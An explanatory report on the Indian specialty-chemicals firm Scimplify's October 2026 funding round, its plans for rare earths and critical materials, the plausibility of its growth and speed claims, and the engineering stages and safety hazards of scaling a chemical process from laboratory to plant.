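# Scimplify's $25 million funding round and the use of AI in critical materials production

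## The funding round, the company and the materials involved

Scimplify, a company in Bengaluru, India, develops specialty chemicals and has other firms manufacture them. Specialty chemicals are bought in modest volumes for a particular use, such as a building block of a medicine, while bulk commodities such as caustic soda sell in large volumes, mostly on price. In October 2026 Scimplify raised $25 million in a round led by Hitachi Ventures, the venture capital arm of the Japanese industrial group Hitachi. The company plans to move into rare earths, a family of 17 similar metals that includes the ingredients of strong magnets, and into other critical metals and chemicals for semiconductors and batteries. China supplies much of the world's demand for several of these materials and has slowed export licences for some, so buyers elsewhere want additional suppliers.

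Scimplify promotes itself as fast, and headlines about the round partly credited AI. Sachin Santhosh, a co-founder, says the company has gone from a customer's requirement to delivered material in two months, rather than the usual 12 to 18. But the company could be growing quickly because Indian factories are cheap and partly idle, with its software playing a small part. It could also be growing and delivering quickly without adding to the supply of rare earths outside China.

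### The October 2026 round

Stanciuc (2026), in *Scimplify raises $25M to speed up critical materials production with AI*, describes the deal as all equity, so the company took on no debt. Two of the new shareholders, the German adhesives and consumer goods maker Henkel and the American plastics producer Teknor Apex, were already Scimplify's customers. A third is identified only as "a Japanese chemical giant" in VCCircle's *Accel-backed Scimplify snags funding from Hitachi's VC arm* (2026), which draws on the company's statement, and in Evertiq's *Indian advanced materials startup Scimplify raises $25 million* (2026). Existing investors Accel, Bertelsmann India Investments, Omnivore and 3one4 Capital also put in more money. The round brings Scimplify's total equity funding to about $80 million.

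Teknor Apex buys from Scimplify, now owns part of it, and will probably also manufacture for it in the United States, according to Bipsiq's *Scimplify Raises $25 Million in Strategic Funding Led by Hitachi Ventures* (2026). Because Teknor Apex is a customer and expects production work, its investment is a less independent judgment of Scimplify than an outsider's would be, though it does know the products. The lead investor, Hitachi Ventures, also had a prior connection to the company, as is common in venture capital. Radhika Ananth, who runs its Indian business, was previously a vice president in Accel's Bengaluru office, as Global Venturing reported when she moved.

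Scimplify had been in talks about larger sums before it raised $25 million. Ramasubramanian (2025), in *Scimplify to tap $100 mn for overseas push*, reported advanced talks in October 2025 for $70–100 million. By April 2026 the figure was $30–40 million, from a group of Japanese investors led by Hitachi Ventures, according to TelecomLive's *Manufacturing startup Scimplify in talks to raise $30-40 million from Hitachi Ventures*. In August, Venture Intelligence's *Speciality chemicals maker Scimplify to raise Rs.181-Cr led by Hitachi Ventures* put the round at 181 crore rupees, or about $19 million. That report doesn't list Henkel or Teknor Apex among the investors, so their money and that of the unnamed Japanese company may account for the roughly $6 million difference between the August and October figures. The reports don't break the total down by investor.

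Hitachi led the round but holds a small stake in Scimplify. Venture Intelligence puts it at 3.28% on the August terms, compared with 15.54% for 3one4 Capital, 13.84% for Accel, 12.14% for Omnivore and 10.26% for Bertelsmann. Those four funds hold just over half the company, before any dilution from the investors who joined later.

Scimplify has described in broad terms how it will use the money. It plans to focus on purifying and processing rare earths and critical metals, and on semiconductor and battery chemicals. It will also fund research laboratories, processing facilities, a larger network of partner plants and further work on SciNode, its AI platform. Stanciuc gives a figure for one item, $7.5 million, or 30% of the round, for the United States. About 90% of Scimplify's manufacturing is in India, and the company intends to extend its network to the US and Japan over the next year.

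According to VCCircle, Scimplify wants both its own physical processing capacity in the US and American partner plants. The partner plants would be able to take over a process from Scimplify's chemists and run pilot batches (small production trials) and validation batches (runs that show the process gives the same result each time).

### How an order works

Forbes India's *Scimplifying the Business of Chemicals* (2025) traces the idea for Scimplify to a conversation Santhosh had on a visit to the US in 2022. A pharmaceutical executive badly needed an intermediate, a compound that chemists make partway through the synthesis of a drug. A factory in Hyderabad could produce it, and both men knew the manufacturer, but the executive was unsure whether the factory could maintain quality, increase volume and keep shipping. Scimplify's business is to take responsibility for these things on the factory's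 behalf.

An order may begin with a compound the customer now buys from China, or with a new material that works in the laboratory but has no manufacturer. Scimplify's scientists choose a chemical route and look for the temperatures, solvents and purification steps that give the same product every time, safely and at a tolerable cost. The company then picks a plant with suitable equipment and hands over the process with instructions, tests and trial batches, a step known in the trade as technology transfer. The plant makes the material, and Scimplify delivers it. If a drum arrives late or out of specification, Scimplify is responsible, and the customer does not have to deal with the plant. Santhosh described the arrangement to Kariappa (2026), in *Chemistry of Systematic Scaling*, as responsibility "from chemical development to delivery and quality for the end customer".

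Salil Srivastava, another founder, put it more briefly in Indian Chemical News' *Our ambition is to take molecules from India to the world* (2025): "We don't build factories, we onboard them." He said India has close to 10,000 chemical plants, many running well below capacity, and that using them more fully could double the country's roughly $50 billion output of specialty chemicals without new construction. Santhosh explained this underuse in Chemical Weekly's *Speciality chemicals start-up, Scimplify, gets additional funding support of $40-mn* (2025). Manufacturers spend millions on plants that can make only a handful of compounds, he said, and when demand for those compounds falls, they lack the research staff to switch to others.

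Both men are arguing for their own business, and the doubling figure comes from them, but the mechanism is plausible. It has a limit that matters for the new plans, because idle capacity is useful only for products that the idle equipment can make.

Reports differ on how many plants take part. Chemical Weekly reported more than 200 manufacturers in March 2025, Forbes India reported more than 150 plants that October, and Bipsiq gives more than 500 a year later. The drop between the first two figures may reflect different counting methods, since Forbes India's covers plants in India and Chemical Weekly's also includes other low-cost countries. The reports do not separate factories that ship every week from any that Scimplify has merely vetted.

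Scimplify's own scientific staff is small compared with that network. Forbes India counted over 15 in-house scientists in October 2025, and Kariappa put the total workforce at 260 in February 2026. The company has a research facility in Hyderabad, which a partner at Bertelsmann praised in Pulse 2.0's *Scimplify*. Srivastava told Indian Chemical News that research also takes place outside that laboratory, through a matchmaking system that connects projects with outside specialists.

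Scimplify coordinates this work with its SciNode software. Capterra's *Scinode Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives the fullest public description. It says the platform maps what each plant can do, matches projects to plants that have passed a preliminary audit, and uses AI to monitor batch records and compliance documents for signs of problems. It also says that scientists on site oversee technology transfer and production. Only two of the 19 listed features mention AI: a virtual assistant and a tool for generating content. Most of the others are standard in factory software, such as batch tracking, production scheduling, purchasing and document control. The entry has no user reviews, and a feature list is weak evidence of how well a system performs. As listed, though, SciNode is mainly a coordination tool. If it saves time, much of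 the saving would probably come from finding plants and managing their paperwork, and less from discovering better chemistry.

### From farm chemicals to electronics

Most accounts date the company to mid-2023, though Forbes India gives September. The founders came from two large Indian business-to-business companies: Zetwerk, which finds factories to make industrial parts to order, and OfBusiness, which supplies raw materials to manufacturers. Srivastava had built a chemicals unit at Zetwerk to $20 million in revenue. Santhosh studied materials science, spent a few years at the bank Credit Suisse and then worked at young companies for about eight years. The third founder, Dheeraj Dhingra, graduated from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. The founders of Zetwerk and OfBusiness are among Scimplify's investors. Like Zetwerk, Scimplify accepts an order, finds a factory to fill it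 and takes responsibility for the result.

Scimplify's first products were chemicals unrelated to metals. When the company, then spelled Scimplifi, raised its first $3.67 million, it served the pharmaceutical, personal care and farm chemical industries, according to India Education Diary's *Scimplifi raises $3.67M to streamline specialty chemicals sourcing and manufacturing*. In August 2024 it raised another $9.5 million. Inc42 described its work in farm chemicals, active drug ingredients, flavours and fragrances, and ImpactAlpha mentioned specialty insecticides and fungicides. Entrackr found emulsifiers, plant growth stimulators and biofertilisers on the company's website, and also reported that Scimplify had manufacturing facilities in Karnataka, Hyderabad and Gujarat. Those may have been partners' plants, since the founders have said the company doesn't build its own.

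Scimplify raised another $40 million in March 2025 but did not change direction immediately. Asked that June about new products, Srivastava named complex drug intermediates and sustainable farm chemical ingredients. He listed personal care, food, nutraceuticals and downstream industrial chemicals as new segments, and did not mention semiconductors, batteries or rare earths. As late as February 2026, the four major clients in Kariappa's profile were two drug makers, Dr. Reddy's and Hetero, and two farm suppliers, Coromandel and Godrej Agrovet.

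By April 2026 the SciNode listing included electronics and energy storage among the industries served. By October the customer list also included TDK, which makes electronic components, and Coherent, which makes lasers and optical materials. Santhosh says energy, electronics and defence now bring in 45% to 50% of revenue, up from under 15% a year earlier. If that is right, the company has made a real shift towards these industries, but only very recently. Most of its track record, including whatever it has learned about running partner plants, comes from organic chemistry for medicines and crops.

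### The materials, and why one kind of plant cannot make them all

A critical material is one that a government or an industry judges to be important and at risk of supply disruption. One example is tungsten, a hard metal with a very high melting point that is used in cutting tools and munitions. Its supply still depended almost entirely on China in August 2026, according to *America's $500 million bet on rare earths* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026). Because these judgements depend on supply as well as use, official lists of critical materials differ between countries and change over time.

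Rare earths are a chemical family, so whether an element belongs does not depend on policy. Neodymium, for example, is a rare earth used with iron and boron to make the powerful permanent magnets in electric motors. The European Union classes the rare earths used in magnets as strategic raw materials, along with tungsten. A neodymium compound that a manufacturer buys in small lots at a guaranteed purity is also a specialty chemical, so it belongs to all three categories.

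For Scimplify's plans, the more useful distinction is between making molecules and separating metals. The drug intermediate in Santhosh's story is an organic (carbon-based) compound that has to be synthesised. A plant for this work has stirred steel or glass-lined vessels that operators can heat and cool, along with filters, stills and dryers. The operators load solvent and raw materials, hold the temperature while the bonds form, wash out the by-products, then crystallise, filter and dry the product. After a thorough cleaning, they can use the same vessels to make a different compound the next month, within the limits of the plant's permits and safety systems, so an outsider can rent the plant's spare time.

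Making purified neodymium oxide mostly involves separation, with little chemical synthesis. The neodymium starts out dissolved in acid with other rare earths from ore or scrap magnets, and it is hard to separate because they behave almost exactly like it. The usual method is solvent extraction. Plants mix the water-based metal solution with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than the next. The two liquids then settle apart, and each flows to another tank to be mixed again. Each pass achieves little separation, so a plant needs a long chain of tanks.

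The small pilot plant described in Saskatchewan Research Council's *REE Processing Technologies and Services* has 150 such stages, each holding about a litre, and makes products above 99.9% purity. The council, a Canadian research body, is also bringing a full facility into service, with sections for dissolving and treating the metals, separating them and smelting them. It expects full operation in 2027, according to the 2026 version of its *Innovation by Design* (2023). A fungicide factory has no such chain of tanks and could not improvise one between orders.

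Semiconductor and battery chemicals are easier for the existing network to add. Ordinary reactors can make many of them, but meeting buyers' limits on trace metals and moisture requires cleaner vessels, better packaging and more sensitive test instruments.

A rare earth buyer can learn little from the number of partner plants, whether 150 or 500, without knowing how many can separate metals. The need for separation also helps explain why Scimplify plans to build its own processing capacity, the one item in the October plan that seems at odds with Srivastava's remark about factories.

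The organic side could help directly in one area, making the organic extractant molecules used to separate rare earths from one another. Ames National Laboratory reported that Marshallton Research Laboratories, an organic chemicals maker in North Carolina, had licensed a rare earth separation technology from two US national laboratories. Scimplify's partners might similarly supply extractants long before any of them ran a separation line. It is unclear whether the company intends this. Its October statement, as reported by VCCircle, refers to "rare earth and critical metals purification and processing" but does not specify a metal, site or tonnage.

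## What the company, its investors and public filings report

Most of the published figures on Scimplify's performance come from one person, Santhosh. Stanciuc's article attributes the delivery time and all the sales figures to him, and cites TechCrunch for the terms of the deal. The customer numbers come from a company statement reported by VCCircle, and the valuation comes from an anonymous source.

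| Claim in October 2026 | Who made it | Comparison given |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of a material in two months | Santhosh | Usually 12 to 18 months |
| Annualised run rate of about $200 million | Santhosh | A third of that a year earlier |
| US sales of about $60 million a year | Santhosh | A sixth of that a year earlier |
| Energy, electronics and defence at 45–50% of revenue | Santhosh | Under 15% a year earlier |
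| Over 40% of the portfolio in advanced materials | Radhika Ananth, Hitachi Ventures | None |
| More than 1,000 customers in 40 countries | Company statement | About 600 customers in 16 countries at the previous round |
| Valuation of $250 million | Unnamed person; the company would not confirm it | $150 million in March 2025 |

Santhosh's delivery claim would be true even if the company had delivered in two months only once. He gives no average, and the published claim doesn't specify the material, the quantity, or whether Scimplify's chemists had to develop a process or found a factory that already made the compound. Scimplify does both kinds of work, as Venture Intelligence's *PE-VC Fund Investments* describes its business as the development, manufacturing and sourcing of chemicals. A sourced compound needs far less chemistry than a new one, so an average that combined the two would also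 be hard to interpret.

Reports disagree on how many countries Scimplify supplies. VCCircle gives 40, Ananth says more than 40, and Bipsiq gives more than 30 in an article from the same week. Santhosh also said more than 30 when he spoke to Kariappa in February, so Bipsiq may have repeated an old number. The difference matters little, because a single drum shipped to a new country adds it to the count, and the total doesn't measure how much customers there buy.

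### What the growth figures imply

A run rate is recent sales, perhaps for a month or a quarter, scaled up to a year. If Scimplify's run rate is now $200 million and has tripled, it was about $67 million in the autumn of 2025. Energy, electronics and defence made up less than 15% of that, or less than about $10 million a year. At 45% to 50% of the current run rate, they bring in $90–100 million a year.

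By Santhosh's numbers, sales to these industries grew at least ninefold in a year. Sales of everything else, including ingredients for medicines and crops, less than doubled, from at least $57 million to between $100 million and $110 million. The newer industries accounted for between 60% and 75% of the total increase.

The US figures imply a similar jump in sales, from about $10 million to $60 million, while sales in the rest of the world grew about two and a half times, from $57 million to $140 million. In March 2025 Santhosh told Chemical Weekly that US customers once locked into Chinese supply chains were already getting better alternatives from India. By his later figures, the company's US sales were still only about $10 million a year that autumn.

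Customer numbers grew much more slowly than sales. They rose by about two-thirds in the 19 months after March 2025, while the run rate tripled in 12 months. The average customer must now be buying at least 1.8 times as much as a year ago, or about $200,000 worth a year. But a handful of large electronics accounts could make up most of the $90–100 million, and losing one would then noticeably reduce sales. The published figures don't include the largest customers' share of sales.

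Ananth says over 40% of the portfolio is in materials for semiconductors, batteries and critical minerals, which is loosely consistent with Santhosh's account. But her categories differ from his, and "portfolio" could refer to the number of products rather than revenue. As an investor, she presumably got her figure from the company, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Sales, margins and the filed accounts

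Specialty chemicals often ship in batches, which makes a run rate volatile. If the rate is one month's sales multiplied by 12, a single $5 million shipment adds $60 million to it, as much as Scimplify's entire reported US business. Santhosh's figure would be easier to judge if the period it was based on were known. Higher prices for scarce materials could also raise sales even if the quantity sold didn't increase.

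Even steady revenue of $200 million would be little guide to profit, because Scimplify pays other companies to make the goods. If it sells a batch for $100,000 and pays the partner plant $85,000, accounting rules generally require it to record the full $100,000 as revenue if it controls the goods before handing them over. A broker that only arranges the sale would record its fee, here $15,000. Scimplify takes responsibility for quality and delivery, which suggests it records the full price, and most of that price may go to the plant.

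On $200 million of sales, a 10% margin over what the plants charge would leave $20 million, and a 25% margin would leave $50 million. That has to cover salaries, laboratories, overseas offices and failed development projects. Scimplify has not published its margin, but the records of similar companies offer some guide.

Its headcount also suggests that much of the revenue pays for work done by others. Kariappa reported 260 employees in February, so $200 million in revenue comes to about $770,000 per employee. Inc42's database entry, *Scimplifi*, lists 377 employees, which would lower the figure to about $530,000. The entry isn't very reliable, since the same page also lists 24 employees and places the company in health technology.

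The only annual results in circulation cover the year to March 2025. Venture Intelligence puts Scimplify's operating income, which in Indian company reports normally means sales, at about 200 crore (2 billion) rupees and its net loss at about 25 crore. At the exchange rate of that month's funding round, that is roughly $23 million in sales and a loss of just under $3 million, or about 12 rupees lost for every 100 in sales.

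These results are far below $200 million but consistent with Santhosh's account. A full year's sales roughly equal the run rate in the middle of that year, here about October 2024. Tripling $23 million gives $69 million for October 2025, close to the $67 million his figures imply, and tripling it again gives a little over $200 million for October 2026. His claim therefore implies that the company tripled two years in a row. The match doesn't prove that it did, because the only filed figure predates both increases.

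Accounts for the year to March 2026 would test the claim that sales tripled. If they tripled at a steady pace, the accounts should show sales of about 600 crore rupees. None of the coverage of the October round cites such accounts for Cocreate Global Technologies, which operates Scimplify. They may not have been available when the deal became public, because Indian companies normally have until about the end of October to file them. Kariappa says Scimplify has set up entities in the US, Japan, Dubai and Indonesia. Consolidated accounts will be more useful, because accounts for the Indian company alone could miss those entities' sales.

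Santhosh told Kariappa in February 2026 that Scimplify had broken even "at an operational level" for six months and expected to break even overall within another six. The operational measure leaves out spending on research and product development, which is a large exclusion for a company that sells its scientific skill. The October reports by VCCircle and Bipsiq don't mention profit, so it is unclear whether Scimplify broke even overall around August, as it expected.

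### Funding rounds and valuation

| Round | Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | December 2023 | $3.67 million | Not reported | Unknown |
| Series A | 2024 | $7 million filed, $9.5 million announced | About $39 million | About 18% of the company for the filed amount |
| Series B | March 2025 | $40 million | $150 million | About 27% |
| Strategic round | October 2026 | $25 million | $250 million, unconfirmed | 10% |

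StartupIntros (2023) dates the seed round to 7 December 2023 and lists four individual investors alongside the venture funds 3one4 Capital and Beenext. Sources give two different amounts for the next round, in 2024.

The lower figure for the Series A round comes from a regulatory filing. Manchanada, in *Scimplify scoops up $7 Mn in Series A led by Omnivore*, reported that Scimplify's board had resolved to issue 17,514 preference shares at 33,676 rupees each, for a total of 59 crore rupees, or about $7 million. Omnivore took 24.7 crore, Bertelsmann 14.82 crore, 3one4 Capital 13.56 crore and Beenext 5.6 crore, which together account for the whole issue to within rounding. The company then announced $9.5 million from the same four investors, according to Entrepreneur India's *Speciality Chemicals Startup Scimplify Raises USD 9.5 Mn Funding Led by Omnivore*.

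Both figures can be right. A filing records the shares created by one resolution, while a company can describe all the money it raised around that time as one "round". The other $2.5 million could be a second issue of shares or a loan. A loan is quite possible, because Venture Intelligence lists Alteria Capital and InnoVen Capital among Scimplify's backers, and both firms specialise in lending to start-ups. However, the announcement mentions neither firm, and only later share filings would show which explanation is correct.

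Published totals for Scimplify's funding reflect the discrepancy between the filed and announced figures. Inc42's total of $50.72 million up to the Series B fits the filed $7 million almost exactly. Chemical Weekly's total of $54 million at the same date, which came from the company, fits the announced figure better. Venture Intelligence reports about $57 million up to October 2025, which may include loans.

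The announced amounts of all four rounds total $78.2 million, matching the figure in Briter, a company database. The "about $80 million" in the October coverage is a fair rounding. That coverage describes the $80 million as equity, but if the disputed part of the Series A was debt, the equity total would be closer to $76 million. The difference is too small to affect any judgement of the company.

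The round valued Scimplify at $250 million after the investment. If all the shares sold were new, investors bought 10% of the company, and the existing shares were worth $225 million, 50% more than in March 2025. If Hitachi, the lead investor, still holds the 3.28% stake reported in August, it paid about $8 million, roughly a third of the round.

The valuation discussed for Scimplify fell during the year in which its sales supposedly tripled. In October 2025, talks reported by Ramasubramanian could have more than doubled the company's $150 million valuation. By April 2026 the talks were at about $300 million, according to TelecomLive, and the round closed at a reported $250 million. All three figures come from unnamed people, and people who leak details of unfinished talks may have reasons to give high numbers. Even so, a company whose sales had tripled might have expected to keep the higher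 valuation.

Scimplify's $250 million valuation is 1.25 times its claimed run rate and about 11 times its last filed annual sales. Fast-growing software companies often sell for many times their revenue because each extra sale costs them little. Investors who pay 1.25 times run rate for a company that is tripling every year probably think it keeps a small part of each sale, or doubt that the latest months' sales will last. They may also have got a good price in a difficult negotiation. Any of these could explain the 1.25 multiple, but it gives little support to the idea that investors valued Scimplify mainly as an AI company.

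### SciNode and the earlier ATOMS platform

When Scimplify raised its Series B in March 2025, Founders' Daily Briefing's *Scimplify raises $40M* called its software by a different name, ATOMS, and described it more simply, as a platform listing chemicals from 5,000 factories in 10 countries. That month, the company told Chemical Weekly that it had relationships with just over 200 manufacturers. Scimplify therefore had no working partnership with the great majority of the factories listed on ATOMS.

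Such a catalogue is still useful, even without advanced AI. A purchasing manager looking for a compound that a factory in Gujarat already makes could find the factory in minutes with a good list, but might spend weeks on calls and trade fairs without one.

Descriptions of SciNode are broader. Bipsiq calls it an AI-enabled platform that integrates scientific development, manufacturing capabilities, quality management and production coordination. Briter says it supports process development, matching projects to facilities, and quality and regulatory work. None of the published descriptions connects SciNode with ATOMS, so it could be a renamed and extended version of ATOMS or a separate system.

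The most important phrase, "supports process development", could cover very different things. Software might propose a cheaper chemical route, predict which solvent will give purer crystals, or choose the next experiment from the results of the last, any of which could save weeks of laboratory work. Or it might just store laboratory notes and send them to the right plant, which could prevent mistakes and delays at the handover, but chemists would still have to run the same experiments. The mostly administrative features in the Capterra listing suggest the second kind, although a company might well keep its more advanced tools out of a public directory.

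No one has published a measurement of what SciNode contributes, such as how many projects used it, how they compare with projects that didn't, or how much time it saves. Scimplify could run a basic test using only its own records. It could take the new materials it developed before and after introducing the software, group them by difficulty, and compare the typical time from order to accepted delivery. It would have to separate out compounds that a partner plant already made, since these would be fast with or without the software.

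Scimplify mostly attributes its speed to factors other than AI. In March 2025 it told Chemical Weekly that it was fast because of its research staff, its ability to move between chemical processes and not being tied to fixed factories. In the October 2026 statement, Santhosh said that innovators "need deep technical expertise and the ability to manufacture complex materials at scale". Ananth's case for investing was that Indian factories sit underused "without the science and quality systems global customers require". Neither quotation mentions AI. Although some of the new money will go to SciNode, the idea that AI makes Scimplify fast comes more from headlines than from any detailed statement by its founders or lead investor.

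### Customers as investors

Henkel and Teknor Apex are customers of Scimplify as well as investors. They have tested its chemicals against a specification and seen whether later deliveries matched, so they have information that a venture fund would struggle to get. A customer that had received bad material or waited months for a late order would be unlikely to buy shares in the supplier. The two companies' investment is therefore reasonable evidence that Scimplify can deliver acceptable chemicals to demanding industrial buyers, at least for the products they buy.

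They also have reasons to invest even if Scimplify isn't an outstanding business. An ownership stake can help a customer secure supply, learn about new materials early and gain some influence over where the supplier builds capacity. Teknor Apex may also get manufacturing work. Hitachi has a similar interest, since Ananth described semiconductors, batteries and critical minerals as central to its businesses. The individual amounts are undisclosed, but for a company of Henkel's size, a few million dollars would be an inexpensive way to maintain close ties with a supplier.

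A customer that owns shares in Scimplify can also help raise the value of its own stake by ordering more. Nothing suggests that Henkel or Teknor Apex has done this, and both need chemicals for their products. But their orders count towards the growth that supports Scimplify's valuation, so it would be useful to know how much of the run rate comes from shareholders.

Only two of the more than 1,000 customers Scimplify reports are known to have invested in it. Satisfied customers are the ones who invest, so these investments don't show how many others were dissatisfied and left quietly. Figures for repeat orders would cover satisfied and dissatisfied customers alike. VCCircle's wider customer list, which includes BASF, the cement maker Holcim and the trading house Marubeni, gives no order sizes, so a company that bought one trial batch could appear beside one that buys every month.

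The existing venture funds, Accel, Bertelsmann, Omnivore and 3one4 Capital, can presumably see the company's accounts, and they chose to invest more. They also own about half the company, so a new round at a higher price raises the value of their existing stakes. Their public praise has changed with the company's pitch. At the time of the Series A, Mark Kahn of Omnivore recommended Scimplify in Entrepreneur India for its affordable, sustainable farm chemicals and green chemistry. Two years later, Ananth recommended it for semiconductors and batteries.

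The industrial investors' backing is weak evidence about Scimplify's rare earth business. Henkel and Teknor Apex probably know Scimplify through organic chemicals and additives, given what they make. TDK and Coherent could better judge its electronic materials, but neither is a named investor. A repeat order from a magnet maker for a separated rare earth would be stronger evidence than any of these shareholdings, but Scimplify has not announced one.

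## The steps from laboratory recipe to delivered material

Scimplify's claimed two-month timeline is hardest to meet for a material that nobody has made in bulk, because it must go through every step from choosing a chemical route to shipping drums. The best public timings come from drug makers, which face stricter rules than most specialty chemical suppliers, so their timelines are probably longer than Scimplify's would be.

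Pfizer chemists Allais, Connor and colleagues (2023) describe the normal progression in *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months*, their account of scaling up the active ingredient of the Covid pill Paxlovid. A process starts with 2–5 grams to show that the chemistry works, then 20–50 grams for engineering and safety checks. Batches of 2–5 kg and 20–50 kg follow, before the factory makes 200–1,000 kg at a time. They put the normal duration at two to three years, including pauses while managers decide which projects to fund. Elsewhere they give "several quarters to over a year", which may leave those pauses out. Either way, Santhosh's figure of 12 to 18 months for the usual time is believable.

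### Routes, laboratory trials and safety tests

A route is the series of reactions that turns raw materials into the product. Chemists search papers and patents for possible routes and compare them on cost, waste, safety and supply. Choosing a good route can save more than any later improvement. Laird (2010), a process chemist and journal editor, cites the antidepressant sertraline, for which a one-step process from a much cheaper raw material replaced a longer synthesis of the key intermediate. Supply can rule out chemistry that works well in the laboratory. Pfizer's team avoided some solvents because it doubted suppliers could provide enough.

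The conditions that chemists test in laboratory trials affect each other. For example, a higher temperature may ruin the product only if the chemist adds the reagent quickly, so changing one variable at a time can miss the best combination. With a statistical method called design of experiments, chemists vary several conditions at once. Laird wrote in 2010 that many Indian companies had not adopted it. If some of Scimplify's partner plants still haven't, the company could gain a good deal from this decades-old method, and it would be hard to distinguish that gain from one due to AI.

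The chemists also need tests, called analytical methods, that measure the product and each important impurity. The plant's laboratory and the customer's must get the same results from them, or the two sides will disagree about whether a shipment is acceptable.

The heat a reaction gives off has to be measured before anyone makes a large batch. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the usual tests. Calorimeters measure how much heat the reaction releases and how fast, and an insulated calorimeter shows what happens if the cooling fails. Other tests determine how large an emergency vent the vessel needs. Small firms often send samples to an outside laboratory, which adds time.

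T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, went straight from a one-litre reactor to a full plant without this work. Its chemist ran about 110 test batches of a petrol additive, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The small reactor occasionally needed heating but never cooling. T2 then built its process around a 2,450-gallon (9,300-litre) vessel, where the first batch heated up unexpectedly and the fifth ran out of control. The company adjusted the recipe and added cooling to the first step. During the 175th batch, in December 2007, the cooling failed and the vessel exploded, killing four people. The chemist's trials had never gone above 193°C, and tests for the investigation found that a second, far more violent reaction begins above 199°C, when sodium attacks the solvent.

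### Heat, mixing and impurities in a larger vessel

A plant vessel with the same shape as a laboratory one but ten times as wide and tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid, which gives off 1,000 times as much heat. Its wall has only 100 times the area, so each square metre has to carry away ten times as much heat. Willmot writes in *Safety by Design* that most scale-up risks come from changes in heat loss.

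Real vessels follow the geometry fairly closely. Laird compares a half-litre laboratory reactor, with about 0.02 square metres of cooling surface, to a 3,800-litre production vessel with 10.7 square metres. The cooling surface per litre falls from 0.04 square metres to 0.0028, a 14-fold drop. (The article prints a factor of 7, but its figures give 14.) Etchells reports in *Why Reactions Run Away* that for every degree the contents are hotter than their surroundings, ordinary laboratory glassware loses 3 to 6 watts per kilogram, while a 2,500-litre reactor typically loses about half a watt per kilogram.

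Poor cooling is dangerous because reactions speed up as they warm. HSE's rule of thumb is that the rate doubles with every 10°C rise. If a reaction running at 60°C with cooling water at 20°C warms to 90°C, it produces about eight times as much heat, but the cooling removes only 1.75 times as much, because heat removal grows in proportion to the temperature gap between the reaction and the water. The same effect can make a material look safer in laboratory tests than it is at plant scale. Etchells describes an explosion involving a material that decomposed at 270–299°C in published laboratory tests. Investigators later found that it would decompose at 153°C at plant scale.

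The usual remedy is to add one ingredient slowly, so that the vessel can shed the heat as the reaction releases it. The safety consultancy Fauske & Associates worked out the limits for one 2,000 kg batch. Boiling the solvent and condensing the vapour removed enough heat for a 35-minute addition. With cooling through the vessel wall instead, the addition would take more than an hour in a nickel-alloy vessel and at least two hours in a glass-lined steel one. A few extra hours barely matter in a project lasting months, but it takes weeks to find out how slow the addition has to be and whether the product survives the longer exposure, which Laird warns it often doesn't.

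Stirring also gets harder as vessels get larger. A common rule is to keep the stirring power per kilogram of liquid constant. For stirrers of the same design, that power is proportional to N³d⁵/V, where N is the stirrer's speed, d its diameter and V the volume. In a vessel ten times as wide, d⁵ rises 100,000-fold and V rises 1,000-fold, so N has to fall to about a fifth (the cube root of 1/100). A reagent then takes nearly five times as long to spread through the vessel. Until it does, it is too concentrated near the inlet and can react with the product. Laird cites a Merck process for attaching a single bromine atom to a molecule, which produced far more of the unwanted versions of the molecule on a large scale. Dissolving the reagent first helped, but the plant never matched the laboratory result.

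Impurities also form while a batch sits. Two liquids that separate in minutes in a glass funnel can take much longer in a tank, and some products slowly break down in contact with water. In Laird's experience, crystallisation and drying cause the most trouble, because an impurity at 0.01% can change the form or size of the crystals, and therefore how fast they filter and dry.

### From the pilot batch to the customer

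A pilot batch exposes such problems while they are still fairly cheap to fix. Pfizer found one late. An intermediate that behaved well in small amounts formed hairlike needles, and in batches above 100 kg these clumped into slurries that the stirrers could not move. Halford (2023) reported in *How to Scale Up a Lifesaving Molecule in a Matter of Months* that the company set up a separate team to find a replacement. The team replaced the lithium salt with a sodium salt.

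*From Bench to Plant* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2004) argues that many batch processes can skip the pilot plant and go directly from the laboratory to production if the laboratory work anticipates the larger scale. T2 skipped the pilot plant without doing that work.

The chosen plant needs a free vessel of the right size that also suits the reaction. One company that Laird advised got a purple product instead of a white one because the mixture had picked up iron from the reactor. Another company's reaction released traces of hydrogen fluoride, which etched the glass lining and put the vessel out of use for a few months. Equipment that ran safely elsewhere also needs a fresh safety review, and a company that places orders in other firms' idle vessels has strong reason not to rush it. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026)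 covers a reactor that its owner moved from a closed Californian site to Kentucky and used to make caramel colouring. Managers there did not know how violently the sugar ingredient could decompose. When a vent valve stuck shut in 2024, the reactor burst and killed two employees. Its emergency relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent this.

Technology transfer then hands the process to people who didn't develop it. Pharmaceutical Processing World recommends a single team drawn from research, safety, engineering and production, possibly including an operator and a mechanic. At Scimplify those people work for at least two companies, so clear instructions matter more than usual. AIChE's *Technology Transfer* (2014) likewise says that planning and support need as much care as the chemistry when the plant is contracted.

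The next step is to make validation batches. *Multibatch Analysis of Process Sensitivity Across Stages* describes how the developers of a chemical used in medical imaging went from 10 grams to 50 and then made three batches of 100 grams, comparing the yield at every stage. For products with a shelf life, someone also has to store samples and retest them later. For drug ingredients, regulators generally expect at least six months of data from warm, humid storage and 12 months from normal storage, but an industrial additive may need far less.

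Customer qualification adds more time. A paint maker might finish its trials in weeks, but an electronics company may need many months because it has to build devices with the material and see whether they fail. Registration can also set a minimum wait. US law generally requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is new to the American market, with exemptions for research samples and a faster procedure for small volumes. Medicines and pesticides come under other laws. A container from India to the US then usually spends about a month or more at sea, which would use up half of Santhosh's two months. Air freight takes days but costs much more.

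### What software can shorten

| Stage | Software could shorten | Software cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Literature search; ranking routes by cost and supply | Trying the route in a flask |
| Laboratory trials | Deciding which experiments to run | Reaction, separation and drying times |
| Safety tests | First estimates from published data | Heat measurements on the actual mixture |
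| Analytical methods | Suggesting test conditions; reading results | Checking the test in each laboratory |
| Pilot batch | Predicting cooling and mixing problems | Running the batch |
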